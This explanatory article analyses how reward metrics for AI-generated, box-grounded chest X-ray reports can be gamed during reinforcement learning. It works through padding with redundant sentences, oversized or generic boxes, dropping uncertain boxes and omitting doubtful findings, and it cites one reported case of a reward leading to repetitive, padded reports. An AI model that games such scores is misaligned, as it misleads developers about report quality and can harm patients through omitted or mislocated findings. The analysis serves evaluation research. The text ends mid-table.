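# Gaming grounding-based checks in radiology report generation

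## How grounded radiology reports are written and checked

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of a medical image. AI systems can now draft these reports for chest X-rays, and some also mark where each finding lies on the image. Developers mostly grade the drafts with software that compares each one with a radiologist's report on the same image. A draft can score higher without being more accurate, and a model trained on these scores can learn to exploit this.

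The patient guide *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, which committees from three North American radiology bodies review, lists the usual parts of a report: the type of exam, the reason for it, earlier images for comparison, the technique, the findings and the impression. The findings go through the body region by region. The impression sums up what matters and recommends any follow-up. According to the guide, if the exam covers an area that the findings do not discuss, the radiologist usually looked there and saw nothing worth telling the doctor.

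### What grounding adds

In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft introduced a model that writes chest X-ray reports and a new task, generating grounded reports. They define a grounded report as a list of sentences from the findings section. Each sentence describes at most one observation and has zero or more boxes showing where the observation lies on the image. "Bilateral pleural effusions" (fluid around both lungs) would normally get two boxes. "No pneumothorax" (no air between lung and chest wall) gets none because there is nothing to point at. "Lungs are clear" also gets none, as does an abnormality without a particular location, such as a diffuse opacity.

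People draw the reference boxes. To build *PadChest-GR*, a public dataset of 4,555 chest X-ray studies, Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) used a language model to split Spanish hospital reports into single-finding sentences. For each abnormal finding, two radiologists then independently drew tight boxes around every area where they could see it. They were told to draw no boxes for a diffuse finding if the boxes would cover more than half the image. About 12% of the abnormal findings ended up with no box.

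A box adds a second claim to the one in the sentence, and a reader can check it quickly. Bannur and colleagues point to findings that are hard to locate from words alone, such as a small pneumothorax or a mass behind the heart. Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson (2025), in *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, add that boxes make a report easier for non-experts to follow and let a radiologist verify an AI draft faster.

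Having radiologists check the drafts takes up the time the drafts are meant to save. Bannur and colleagues had one thoracic radiologist review twenty MAIRA-2 drafts sentence by sentence, while their automatic scores covered 2,461 test images from a single dataset. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a 2026 evaluation of another model, also relied mostly on software, which scored 3,000 studies while a radiologist reviewed 100. Training that depends on scores needs far more of them, because every draft the model generates must be scored.

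### RadFact

Bannur and colleagues published their own check, RadFact, along with the model. RadFact tests for entailment. A text entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the text is. For each sentence in the draft, RadFact prompts a language model (Llama3-70B-Instruct, with ten worked examples) with that sentence and all the reference sentences. The language model labels the draft sentence as entailed or not and lists the reference sentences that serve as evidence. RadFact then checks each reference sentence against the whole draft in the same way.

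Entailment between two sentences can hold in only one direction. "There is persistent consolidation in the left lung base" entails "left basilar consolidation is present", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first because it omits that the consolidation has persisted. A sentence may also match more than one other sentence. "Bilateral pleural effusions" entails a left effusion and a right one, and both are needed to entail "bilateral".

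Six scores come out of this, three of precision (about the draft's sentences) and three of recall (about the reference's sentences):

- Logical precision is the share of draft sentences that the reference entails. Invented findings lower it.
- Logical recall is the share of reference sentences that the draft entails. Omissions lower it.
- Grounding precision and recall look only at sentences that have boxes and have already passed the entailment test. They give the share whose boxes also overlap well enough with the boxes of the evidence sentences.
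- Spatial precision and recall give the share of all sentences with boxes that pass both tests.

In the example used throughout, a radiologist writes four sentences: "small left pleural effusion", "right lower zone opacity", "no pneumothorax" and "heart size normal". The first two each have a box marking the finding on the image. The model gets everything right except that it places the opacity on the left, in both the sentence and the box.

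| Score | Sentences that count | Sentences that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical precision | 4 in the draft | effusion, pneumothorax, heart | 3/4 |
| Logical recall | 4 in the reference | effusion, pneumothorax, heart | 3/4 |
| Grounding precision | 1 in the draft (effusion) | effusion | 1/1 |
| Spatial precision | 2 in the draft (effusion, opacity) | effusion | 1/2 |

The scores in the table hold if the model's effusion box is good enough to pass. Grounding recall and spatial recall equal the corresponding precision scores. The single mistake takes one point off both precision and recall, because the draft's left opacity has no support in the reference and the reference's right opacity has none in the draft.

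Grounding precision is perfect here, even though the draft points at the wrong lung, because sentences that fail the entailment test are dropped before boxes are compared. Bannur and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a version of their model without ordinary, box-free report writing. Its logical precision fell from 73.5% to 68.9%, while its grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%. They suggest that the weaker model wrote fewer correct sentences but boxed a larger share of them correctly. A grounding score alone is therefore not very informative.

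RadFact has other limits, several of which its designers list. Every sentence has equal weight, so "heart size normal" counts as much as a sentence reporting an effusion. A partly correct sentence counts as wrong, so a draft that correctly reports a pneumothorax but misses that it has improved gets no credit for that sentence. The judge model also makes mistakes. Llama3-70B gave the right verdict in 92.0% of test cases, and GPT-4 in 93.2%. Scoring a report takes six or seven verdicts on average, so if Llama3's error rate holds in use and its mistakes fall at random, about two in five reports will receive at least one wrong verdict.

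### Overlap between boxes

The usual measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If one of two identical boxes moves sideways by half its width, the IoU falls to 1/3, because the boxes now share half a box's area and together cover one and a half. When a finding has several boxes, a common procedure, which *CURE* (2026) follows, is to merge each of the two sets being compared into one region and then compare the regions.

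RadFact uses a one-sided test instead, under which at least half of the area of a sentence's boxes must lie inside the evidence boxes.

Radiologists do not agree perfectly on where to draw boxes. In PadChest-GR, the median IoU between the official boxes for a finding and the other radiologist's boxes was 0.530. Two boxes of equal size with that IoU share about 69% of their area. Some of this disagreement is stylistic, because radiologists sometimes marked a scattered pattern with many small boxes and sometimes with one large one. An overlap test has to be loose enough to accept such differences, so it can also accept boxes that carry little information.

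### Four other metrics

Four older or simpler checks will come up repeatedly. All of them compare text only and ignore boxes.

CheXbert is a program that labels a report for 14 chest X-ray observations, and the CheXbert F1 score measures how well the draft's labels match the reference's. RadGraph-F1 turns each report into a graph, with clinical terms as nodes and the relations between them as edges. It scores the match of nodes and the match of edges separately and averages the two, as the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains. RadCliQ combines RadGraph-F1, a CheXbert similarity and two general measures of text similarity (BLEU and BERTScore) into one number, according to another review, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a metric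 of the same name, in which a language model counts matched findings and clinically significant errors. The score is the number of matches divided by the sum of matches and errors.

CheXbert and GREEN score the four-sentence example differently. CheXbert's labels don't record left or right, so the draft gets full marks despite the misplaced opacity. GREEN has an error type for wrong location. If its judge counts three matches and one significant error, the score is 3/(3+1), or 0.75.

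In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) tested how well these metrics agree with radiologists' error counts. They used 50 X-ray studies, each with four candidate reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. They took pairs of candidates for the same X-ray and checked whether each metric gave the better score to the report with fewer errors. Excluding ties, GREEN ordered 73.9% of pairs correctly, RadFact 72.6%, RadGraph-F1 65.3% and CheXbert F1 59.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

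Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had radiologists judge 970 generated reports against the images. The correlation with the radiologists' verdicts, averaged by study, was 0.70 for GREEN, about 0.48 for RadCliQ and 0.37 for RadGraph-F1. For CheXbert F1 it was slightly negative and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The better metrics therefore reflect report quality, but imperfectly.

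### When the reference is incomplete

Every check described so far treats the radiologist's report as the truth. Suppose the X-ray in the example also shows an old rib fracture that the radiologist did not write down. If the model adds a correct sentence about the fracture, its report has five sentences, of which the reference entails three, and its logical precision drops from 3/4 to 3/5. RadFact counts a statement as not entailed if the reference neither supports nor contradicts it, so it scores a real but unrecorded fracture the same as an invented one.

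The convention is defensible, given how radiologists write. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) openly adopt it for their own metric, which treats any abnormality the reference does not mention as absent. But references are less reliable than this suggests. In the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues, radiologists who looked at the images judged 30 of the 97 original reports clinically inadmissible. That figure need not reflect omissions alone, and the 97 studies were the ones the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample. Even so, it is a large share of bad references. This should be less of a problem in PadChest-GR, because its radiologists excluded studies with incomplete lists of findings.

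Schwartz and colleagues point out that if the radiologist and the model both miss a fracture, comparing their reports will not reveal the error, so the model is not penalized. For reasons like these, *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) does not use the word "hallucination" when the labels that software has extracted from two reports don't match. It uses "automated report-label discordance", which describes what the software measures.

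RadRef, a metric by Schwartz and colleagues, scores a draft without a radiologist's reference report. It instead compares the draft with a reading of the X-ray by a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text). With a strong image model, RadRef ordered 73.1% of the pairs correctly, about as well as GREEN. With a much smaller model from the same family, it ordered only 43.3% correctly. RadRef avoids errors caused by a radiologist's omissions, but it is vulnerable to the image model's mistakes.

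### Scores as training rewards

Bannur and colleagues trained MAIRA-2 to predict the next word of reports that people had written, and used RadFact only to evaluate the trained model. Reinforcement learning uses a score during training. The model writes a whole report, a program assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward reports more likely.

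Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is one such algorithm. It has the model write several reports for the same X-ray, scores them all, and reinforces those that score above the group's average while discouraging those below. If four drafts score 0.60, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90, the average is 0.75, so training pushes the model towards the last draft and away from the first. Because drafts are compared only with others for the same X-ray, a hard image that lowers all their scores does not cause them all to be discouraged. But GRPO reinforces the best draft regardless of why it scored highest. The draft may have put the opacity on the correct side, or it may have used phrasing that the metric happens to favour.

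Radiology metrics are already used as training rewards. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), for example, includes an average of three variants of the RadGraph score in its reward. One practical reason to prefer a lightweight metric like RadGraph is speed. Bannur and colleagues found that RadFact took about 17 seconds per report on a machine with four A100 graphics processors. At that rate, scoring a thousand drafts would take nearly five hours.

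### Gaming, honest error and the evidence for each

The misplaced opacity is an ordinary error, and it correctly lowers the draft's score. Gaming means raising a score, intentionally or not, without raising the accuracy that the score should measure. If the model left the opacity on the wrong side and added a fifth sentence, "there is no air in the pleural space", it would only be restating "no pneumothorax". The reference would then entail four of the five sentences, and logical precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.80, although the reader would learn nothing new about the patient. When a model picks up such a habit because the score is its training reward, it is usually called reward hacking.

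A single report rarely shows whether the model left out a finding because it failed to detect it or because training rewarded leaving findings out, since the text looks the same in both cases. Claims about gaming therefore rest on three kinds of evidence that differ in strength.

The repeated sentence above is an example of a loophole that anyone can deduce from the scoring rule's definition of logical precision, without an experiment. Such a deduction shows that the loophole exists in the rule as written, but not that any model uses it, and a language-model judge may not follow the rule exactly.

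In **a test on edited reports**, researchers change reports on purpose and see how the scores respond. For instance, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) instructs a language model to insert a set number of errors of one type, such as an omitted finding, while keeping the report plausible. This tests the whole check as it runs in practice, including the judge. But the edits also need checking. Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 CT reports in three versions each, with up to seven errors per version, all meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists who read the versions rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. Edited reports also show only how a score would respond if a model wrote that way.

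**A behavior that appeared in training** is the only grade of evidence that shows a model found the loophole by itself. Corbière and colleagues cite a case in which a GREEN-based reward led to longer reports, mostly through repetition, which is the padding trick from the example. Evidence of this kind usually comes from one model, one reward and one dataset. It also needs a second measure outside the reward, ideally radiologists looking at the images, because the reward goes up in training whether the reports improve or the model learns to pad them.

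## How large or generic boxes can pass an overlap test

Bannur and colleagues define RadFact's overlap rule so that a sentence passes if at least 50% of the pixels in its boxes fall inside the combined boxes of its evidence sentences. A sentence can therefore pass with up to half of its box pixels outside the evidence boxes.

### The 50% rule in two directions

RadFact applies this rule twice. For precision, the sentence comes from the draft, so at least half of the predicted box must lie inside the reference box. For recall, the sentence comes from the reference, so at least half of the reference box must lie inside the predicted box.

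A reference box of area 10 in an image of area 200 covers 5% of the image. Zhang and colleagues give 5% as the average for a pneumothorax in MS-CXR, a public set of chest X-ray phrases with hand-drawn boxes.

| Predicted box | Share of it inside the reference box | Share of the reference box inside it | Passes | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image (area 200) | 5% | 100% | recall only | 0.05 |
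| Tiny box inside the finding (area 1) | 100% | 10% | precision only | 0.10 |
| Twice the area, containing the finding | 50% | 100% | both | 0.50 |
| Same size, shifted by half its width | 50% | 50% | both | 0.33 |

A box over the whole image always passes a recall test, and a tiny box inside the finding always passes a precision test, but neither box passes both. Requiring both limits a box to between half and twice the reference area.

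Passing RadFact in both directions also guarantees an IoU of at least 1/3. Call the predicted area P, the reference area R and the shared area I. Passing precision means P is at most 2I, and passing recall means R is at most 2I. The two boxes together cover P + R − I, which is then at most 3I, so the IoU is at least 1/3. The shifted box in the last row has an IoU of exactly 1/3. A test that requires an IoU of at least 0.5 is stricter, because any box that passes it also passes RadFact in both directions, while the shifted box passes RadFact but fails this test.

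Bannur and colleagues treat a larger region as "more specific" than a smaller one inside it, because it is a stronger claim about where the finding is. This makes sense if a box means that the finding fills the area. A whole-image box is then an overclaim, and it rightly scores badly on precision. But a reader may take a box to mean only that the finding is somewhere inside it. A whole-image box then gives almost no information about location, yet it still gets full credit if only recall is measured. The annotation instructions for MAIRA-2 are closer to this second reading, since they call for boxes that are as specific as possible while containing the finding.

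Findings with several boxes are easier to game, because RadFact pools the boxes' pixels. Suppose the reference says "bilateral pleural effusions" and has two boxes of equal size. A draft with the same sentence but a box on only the left effusion passes precision, because its box lies inside the reference boxes. It also passes recall, because it covers exactly half of the reference pixels, so leaving out the box on the right effusion lowers neither score.

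Extra boxes can also pass the test. In the four-sentence example, the model put the right lower zone opacity on the left. Suppose it instead writes "lower zone opacity", without a side, and draws equal boxes in both lungs, with the right one matching the reference. The reference entails the sentence, and half of the boxed area is correct, so spatial precision rises from 1/2 to 2/2. Only logical recall still reflects the problem, because the draft doesn't specify the lung.

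### MAIRA-2's grounding scores

Bannur and colleagues ran RadFact on MAIRA-2's grounded reports for GR-Bench, a private set of 1,231 studies from US hospitals, and for the 915 test studies in PadChest-GR.

| Score | GR-Bench | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding precision | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Grounding recall | 90.6% | 76.6% |
| Spatial precision | 33.5% | 37.1% |
| Spatial recall | 34.2% | 23.8% |

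On GR-Bench, MAIRA-2's boxes nearly always cover at least half of the reference boxes, but they fall mostly outside the reference boxes much more often than they cover less than half of them. Oversized boxes would produce this gap, but so would boxing correct sentences that the radiologist left without a box. Such a sentence fails precision but doesn't count toward recall, because the reference sentence has no box to test. On PadChest-GR, the gap is small and in the opposite direction.

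In a separate test, Bannur and colleagues gave MAIRA-2 the reference report up to the point where a finding's boxes begin and let it complete the boxes. On GR-Bench, 68.7% of the predicted pixels were correct, and the boxes covered 84.1% of the reference pixels. If those figures pool the pixels of all findings, the predicted area was 1.22 times the reference area (84.1% divided by 68.7%). The same calculation gives 1.05 for PadChest-GR (66.9% divided by 63.5%). So MAIRA-2's boxes were probably somewhat too large on GR-Bench, but far from the doubling that RadFact allows. Its training never used an overlap score as a reward, so any excess size came from its training data, not reward hacking.

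The spatial scores matter more to a reader. Dividing spatial precision by grounding precision gives the share of boxed sentences whose wording was correct, which is about 49% on GR-Bench and 46% on PadChest-GR. Logical precision on GR-Bench was higher, at 74.1%, because it also counts sentences without boxes, many of which only report that something is normal. About one in three boxed findings on GR-Bench had both a correct sentence and a correct location, even though grounding precision was close to 70%.

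In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues gave MAIRA-2 the reference sentences from PadChest-GR, merged each finding's boxes into one region and required an IoU of at least 0.5. The model passed for 43.9% of the findings that have boxes, compared with a RadFact grounding precision of 80.2% on the same studies. The two figures cover different sentences, since RadFact compares boxes only when the model has described the finding correctly, and those findings may be easier to locate. But the stricter test probably explains much of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues required only that the center of a predicted box fall inside the reference region, MAIRA-2 scored 79.5% on findings with a single box, so it usually found the right area but got the extent wrong.

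MAIRA-2 did worst on findings with several boxes. Zhang and colleagues also used an exact-set test, in which every reference box needs its own match at an IoU of 0.5 and no predicted box may be left over. This test would catch a single box drawn for two effusions. MAIRA-2 passed it on 14.9% of the 255 findings with more than one box.

### Boxing only the easy findings

A model can also raise its score by leaving boxes out. RadFact's grounding precision and spatial precision count only draft sentences that have boxes, so removing a doubtful box removes the sentence from both denominators. The logical scores don't change, because they don't use boxes.

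Suppose a draft correctly describes four findings that all have boxes in the reference. The model's box would pass 90% of the time for two of them and 20% for the other two. Its expected grounding precision is 0.55 if it boxes all four findings and 0.90 if it boxes only the easy two.

Recall limits the trick. By the definitions in Bannur and colleagues' paper, a boxed reference sentence stays in the recall denominator whether or not the draft has a box for it, and with no predicted box there is nothing for the reference box to overlap. Expected recall therefore falls from 0.55 to 0.45. (An implementation that skipped reference sentences whose evidence has no box would remove this penalty.)

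Combining the two scores does not fully remove the incentive for a model to leave out its least certain boxes. Zhang and colleagues report RadFact's results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example, F1 rises from 0.55 to 0.60 when the model drops the two hard boxes. If the same boxes pass in both directions, adding a box raises F1 only when its chance of passing is more than half the current F1.

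Omitting low-confidence boxes can be good practice, since a misleading box may be worse than none. Zhang and colleagues' own system, MedGrounder, discards boxes below a tuned confidence threshold of 0.8. But readers most need boxes for findings that are hard to locate, and a score that rises when those boxes are removed does not reflect that loss.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose object locator directly on PadChest-GR, without first training it on chest anatomy, and it scored points by drawing almost no boxes. It correctly drew no box for 99.8% of the sentences that needed none, but scored 1.5% on the center test, which measures whether boxes land in the right place. It still scored 41.3% on the exact-set test across all sentences, because about 41% of the test sentences have no reference box and an empty answer to those is exactly right. MAIRA-2 scored 60.7% on the same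 measure. No reward encouraged the locator to omit boxes, and the center test revealed the problem.

### Usual positions

Many findings appear in predictable places. An enlarged heart is in the heart's usual position, and fluid around the lungs tends to collect near the bottom of the lungs when the patient is upright. A model could therefore box the typical location of the finding it reports without detecting any sign of it in the image.

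A model can draw an accurate box for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) by finding the heart, without judging whether it is too big. Such a box does little to help a reader verify the sentence it accompanies. MedGrounder passed the exact-set test on every cardiomegaly phrase in the MS-CXR test set, compared with 38.9% of pneumothorax phrases and 16.7% of lung opacity phrases. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the close match between cardiomegaly boxes and the outline of the heart. Cardiomegaly accounts for 232 of the 1,020 training boxes in MS-CXR, so a model can do well on a large part of the data just by finding the heart.

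For other findings, anatomy is a weaker but still useful guide. Zhang and colleagues compared each MS-CXR box with the closest anatomical region that software had marked on the same image. The average IoU was 0.62 for cardiomegaly, 0.56 for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), 0.51 for pneumonia and 0.35 for lung opacity. These averages overstate how well the strategy would work, because choosing the closest region requires knowing where the MS-CXR box is. Still, three of the four are above 0.5, the level at which a box is sure to pass RadFact in both directions.

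The direct test would be to compare each grounding score with that of a baseline that ignores the image and gives each finding its average box from the training data. MAIRA-2's published scores don't include such a baseline. The nearest comparison is a version of MedGrounder that Zhang and colleagues trained only on anatomical regions, without any boxes drawn around actual findings. On MS-CXR, 39.8% of its answers reached an IoU of 0.5, compared with 60.3% after training on the dataset's own boxes. On PadChest-GR, the figures were 20.1% and 46.6%. Locating the named anatomy was thus enough for about two thirds of the final score on MS-CXR and less than half on PadChest-GR. An average-box baseline would probably score lower, because this version of MedGrounder uses the image and can adapt to a patient's anatomy.

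Models also seem to learn where a dataset tends to put its boxes. When Zhang and colleagues added PadChest-GR boxes to the MS-CXR training data, exact-set accuracy on MS-CXR fell by 35.7 points for pleural effusion and 25.0 for atelectasis. For both findings, the average box position differs between the two datasets. For cardiomegaly, where the positions match, accuracy didn't change. The test set has only 176 phrases spread over eight diseases, so these drops are based on few cases.

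### When the location is uncertain

A wide box can reflect uncertainty about a finding's location rather than carelessness. Suppose a model has narrowed the location to two equally likely regions that sit side by side. Each has an area of 10, and they overlap by 2. The model can box one region or draw a single box of area 18 over both.

The wide box contains the true region either way, so its IoU is always 10/18, or 0.56. It always passes an IoU threshold of 0.5 and RadFact in both directions. If the model picks one region instead, it is exactly right half the time. The other half, its box shares only 2 units of area with the true region, so the IoU is 2/18 and it fails every test. Under a pass-or-fail rule, the wide box always scores 1, while picking one region scores 0.5 on average.

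Under raw IoU, the two strategies tie at 0.56, since picking one region scores an average of (1 + 2/18)/2. The tie holds for any two regions of equal size and equal probability, as long as the wide box covers exactly their combined area. If one region is even slightly more likely, picking it scores higher on average. At 70% confidence, picking the likelier region averages 0.73, against 0.56 for the wide box. With a threshold of 0.5, the wide box still does better, passing 100% of the time against 70%.

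A wide box may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty about where a finding is, and a radiologist might prefer it to a guess at a precise location. But a pass-or-fail score gives a wide box the same mark as a precise one. Training on that score doesn't reward the model for narrowing the location, even if closer analysis of the image would make that possible.

One box can cover both candidate regions and keep an IoU of 0.5 with each only if the regions touch or overlap. This doesn't work when it is unclear whether a finding is on the left or the right, because the box would also have to include the heart and spine between the two regions.

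### Box rewards in three training runs

Developers have already used overlap as a reward in medical imaging, and they have turned it into a number in different ways.

*MedGround-R1* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model with GRPO to draw one box for a given phrase. The model earned 1 point if the IoU exceeded 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It also earned a point for correct formatting and a smaller reward for how well the image inside the box matched the phrase, as judged by a separate model.

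In *Reason Like a Radiologist*, Jing, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained their model, BoxMed-RL, to link phrases to regions using a reward of raw IoU plus a formatting point. They then froze the model and trained a small add-on to write reports by predicting the next word. Leaving out the box-reward stage lowered the reports' GREEN score from 0.310 to 0.280. This suggests the stage helped the wording, but GREEN ignores boxes, so it doesn't measure their size.

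*MedMO* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that allows several boxes. The reward matches predicted and reference boxes one to one, choosing the pairing that fits best overall. It then scores each pair on the distance between corners, with a weight of 5, and on generalized IoU, with a weight of 2. Generalized IoU is a variant of IoU that falls below zero when boxes are far apart.

The table applies the location part of each reward to one 100-by-100 image with a single 25-by-25 reference box in the lower part of one lung (x and y both from 60 to 85).

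| Prediction | Xu and colleagues | Jing and colleagues | Deria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Centered box, 1.9 times the area | 1 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Same size, in the other lung | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Whole image | 0 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Exact box plus one in the other lung | one box only | one box only | 1 |

The threshold reward gives the same score to an exact box and one of nearly twice the area. Raw IoU scores the exact box higher, but it also ranks a box around the whole image above a wrong guess, so a model that cannot locate the finding earns more by boxing everything. MedMO's reward ranks the wrong guess above the whole image. It also gives a box on the wrong lung more than half the maximum reward, because the corners of a misplaced box may still be fairly close to the correct ones. GRPO compares answers only with one another, so high rewards for bad boxes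 do no harm in themselves, but they make the average reward hard to interpret. Deria and colleagues report that the average rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100 training steps and then leveled off. This figure does not mean 45% overlap, and it is not directly comparable with the table because their data include microscope images with many cells to box, where each missed cell lowers the reward.

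The last row of the table shows the larger gap. MedMO's reward has an optional penalty for extra boxes, but it defaults to zero, so the matching step keeps the best box and ignores the rest. In the two-region example, the wide box and the random pick tie under this reward, as they do under raw IoU. However, a model that draws both candidate regions as separate boxes gets the full score. Other parts of MedMO's total reward, such as a penalty for overlong answers, might discourage long lists of boxes.

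*An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026), which trains a model to locate passages on document pages, uses a reward that penalizes duplicate boxes. If a model draws five nearly identical boxes around one target, only one can match and the other four count against it.

When an image has no reference boxes, MedMO gives a box reward of 0.5 whatever the model draws. GRPO reinforces only answers that beat their group's average, so the box reward provides no training signal on these images, where every answer gets the same 0.5. When the reference does have a box, drawing none earns 0. Under the default settings, drawing a box therefore never lowers the reward and sometimes raises it, so the reward doesn't discourage the model from drawing a box for "no pneumothorax".

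### Evidence from trained models

All of this shows what a reward permits. Whether models learn to draw oversized boxes is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed.

Xu and colleagues' results on MS-CXR suggest that their model did not learn to produce boxes that barely pass the overlap test. If it had, its successful boxes would have clustered just above the threshold, an IoU of 0.5. But 83.1% of its boxes passed, and the average IoU over all boxes was 0.79. Even if every failed box had an IoU of almost 0.5, the successful ones must have averaged at least 0.85. Without the image-matching term, the same calculation gives a similar lower bound of 0.79. On ChestX-ray8, another chest X-ray dataset, the lower bound is only 0.55, which is consistent with either tight or loose boxes.

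Xu and colleagues also removed the overlap reward and kept the other two terms. The average IoU fell to 0.03. A whole-image box would have scored higher, since even the smallest findings in MS-CXR cover about 5% of the image on average. The model was therefore apparently drawing boxes in the wrong places rather than making them very large.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MedLoc-R1*, compared rewards more directly. They trained the same small model with a fixed IoU threshold of 0.5, with raw IoU, and with a threshold that starts at 0.3 and rises towards 0.8 as the model improves. These are their results for locating the heel bone on X-rays:

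| Reward | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 66.8% | 4.2% |
| Raw IoU | 74.2% | 11.5% |
| Rising threshold | 94.2% | 47.4% |

With the fixed threshold, two thirds of the boxes reached the required overlap, but almost none exceeded it by much. This could mean that the model had learned to do just enough to earn the reward, or that it had learned slowly, which is the explanation Yang and colleagues favor. Early in training, all eight attempts at an image may miss the threshold and earn zero, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce. This must have happened often, because the untrained model reached an IoU of 0.5 on only 13.6% of the heel images. The fixed-threshold model also did worse than the others at the 0.5 threshold itself, where a model that was successfully exploiting it should have done well.

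Yang and colleagues write that boxes from the fixed-threshold model were often oversized or shifted, and they give the coordinates for two examples. One is a box for a heel that covers 3.6 times the area of the reference, but its IoU is 0.23, so it would have received no reward under the rule used to train the model. The other, for a nodule on a thyroid ultrasound, is smaller than the reference and has an IoU of 0.31. Both are ordinary errors. A box that exploited the threshold would pass, so it would have to be less than twice the size of the reference.

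If the average box area, relative to the reference, grew during training while the reward rose, that would be strong evidence of gaming. No one appears to have published a plot of this relative area for a radiology training run. Deria and colleagues plot the average box reward, and Yang and colleagues plot reward, threshold and accuracy, but none of these measures distinguishes a box that is too large from one that is slightly off to the side.

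Some developers include box size in the reward. *MedReasoner* (2025), which trains a model to locate regions in medical images, adds a term that compares the area and proportions of the predicted box with those of the reference. The comparison is logarithmic, so a box with twice the right area gets the same penalty as one with half. *GUI-G²* (2025) describes an earlier system, GUI-G1, which locates buttons and other elements on computer screens and whose reward also depends on the size of the predicted box. Other corrections compare a box with random boxes of the same area, or give credit for a box only when the finding is also correct. A size term lowers the reward for oversized boxes, but it doesn't stop a model from placing a generic box in the usual position, because a typical heart box is about the right size for a normal heart.

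## Leaving findings out: comparing models with an empty report and a normal template

In the four-sentence example, the model can raise its score by deleting the sentence with the misplaced opacity. The reference entails all three remaining sentences, so logical precision rises from 3/4 to 3/3. Logical recall stays at 3/4, because the draft didn't support the reference's right lower zone opacity even before the deletion. F1 rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

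A score should reward deleting a false statement, because that improves the report. But a model can only estimate how likely each statement is to be true, and the scoring rule determines how high that probability must be for stating a finding to raise its expected score. If the threshold is high, the model scores best by leaving out findings that are probably there. Readers of radiology reports usually take silence to mean that nothing important was visible, so a report that omits a pneumothorax reads much like one that denies it.

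### Safe normal sentences

Two of the four reference sentences, "no pneumothorax" and "heart size normal", are true of many patients. A draft with only those two sentences has a logical precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/4, and a program could write it without using the image.

Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive language—image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, adapted RadFact to CT scans in two variants. RadFact-CT (+/-) scores every statement, and RadFact-CT (+) scores only statements that report an abnormality. Both use logical precision and recall and ignore boxes. Applied to the example, the two ways of counting give these F1 scores:

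| Draft | All statements | Abnormal findings only |
|---|---|---|
| Original, opacity on the wrong side | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Opacity deleted | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Two normal sentences only | 0.67 | 0 |

Counting only abnormal findings removes all credit for the safe normal sentences, but it does not discourage the deletion, which gains 0.17 under this variant and 0.11 under the other.

The choice of variant also changes how real systems compare. Wald and colleagues trained the same language model to write chest CT reports with several image encoders, the components that turn a scan into input for the language model. Their own encoder beat the best competitor by 9 points of F1 on abnormal findings, but some competitors scored slightly higher when normal statements also counted. Normal statements dominate that combined score because they are much more common, and Wald and colleagues warn that they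 can hide a model's failure to detect disease. Their best system reached an F1 of only about 22% on abnormal findings.

### When stating a finding pays

Suppose a finding has probability p of being in the reference, a miss carries a penalty of 1, and an unsupported finding carries a penalty of w. The expected penalty is p for leaving the finding out and (1 − p)w for stating it, so stating it has the lower expected penalty when p is greater than w/(1 + w). This threshold is 50% if both errors carry the same penalty, 67% if the penalty for an unsupported finding is twice that for a miss, and 20% if it is a quarter of that for a miss.

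Here p is the probability that the finding is in the reference, which can be lower than the probability that the patient has it. If radiologists write down 80% of real findings of a given type, a finding to which the model gives a 60% probability of being real has a 48% chance of being in the reference. If extra and missing findings carry equal penalties, the model should leave this one out, even though it is more likely than not to be real.

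F1 has a different threshold. Over a large set of reports, F1 is 2T/(S + R), where T is the number of correct findings stated, S is the total number stated, and R is the number in the references. Stating one more finding that has probability p of being in the reference adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. To maximize F1, a model should therefore state every finding whose probability is above half of the best F1 it can achieve. This is the same rule as for doubtful boxes. Since F1 is at most 1, the threshold can never exceed 50%. A weak model whose best possible F1 is 0.22 should state any finding with at least an 11% chance of being in the reference.

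F1 therefore tends to reward guessing at a doubtful finding more than leaving it out, at least when it covers only abnormal findings. But if counting safe normal sentences as well raises the best achievable F1 from 0.4 to 0.8, the probability threshold for including a doubtful abnormality doubles from 20% to 40%.

Scoring by precision alone is the extreme case. Precision is the average p of the stated findings, so adding a finding less certain than that average lowers the score. The best strategy is therefore to state only the most certain finding.

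The table shows all these rules for a model that reads many scans, each with three possible findings whose chances of being in the reference are 90%, 60% and 30%. The cost columns give the expected cost per scan.

| Findings stated | Precision | F1 | Cost, w = 0.25 | Cost, w = 1 | Cost, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
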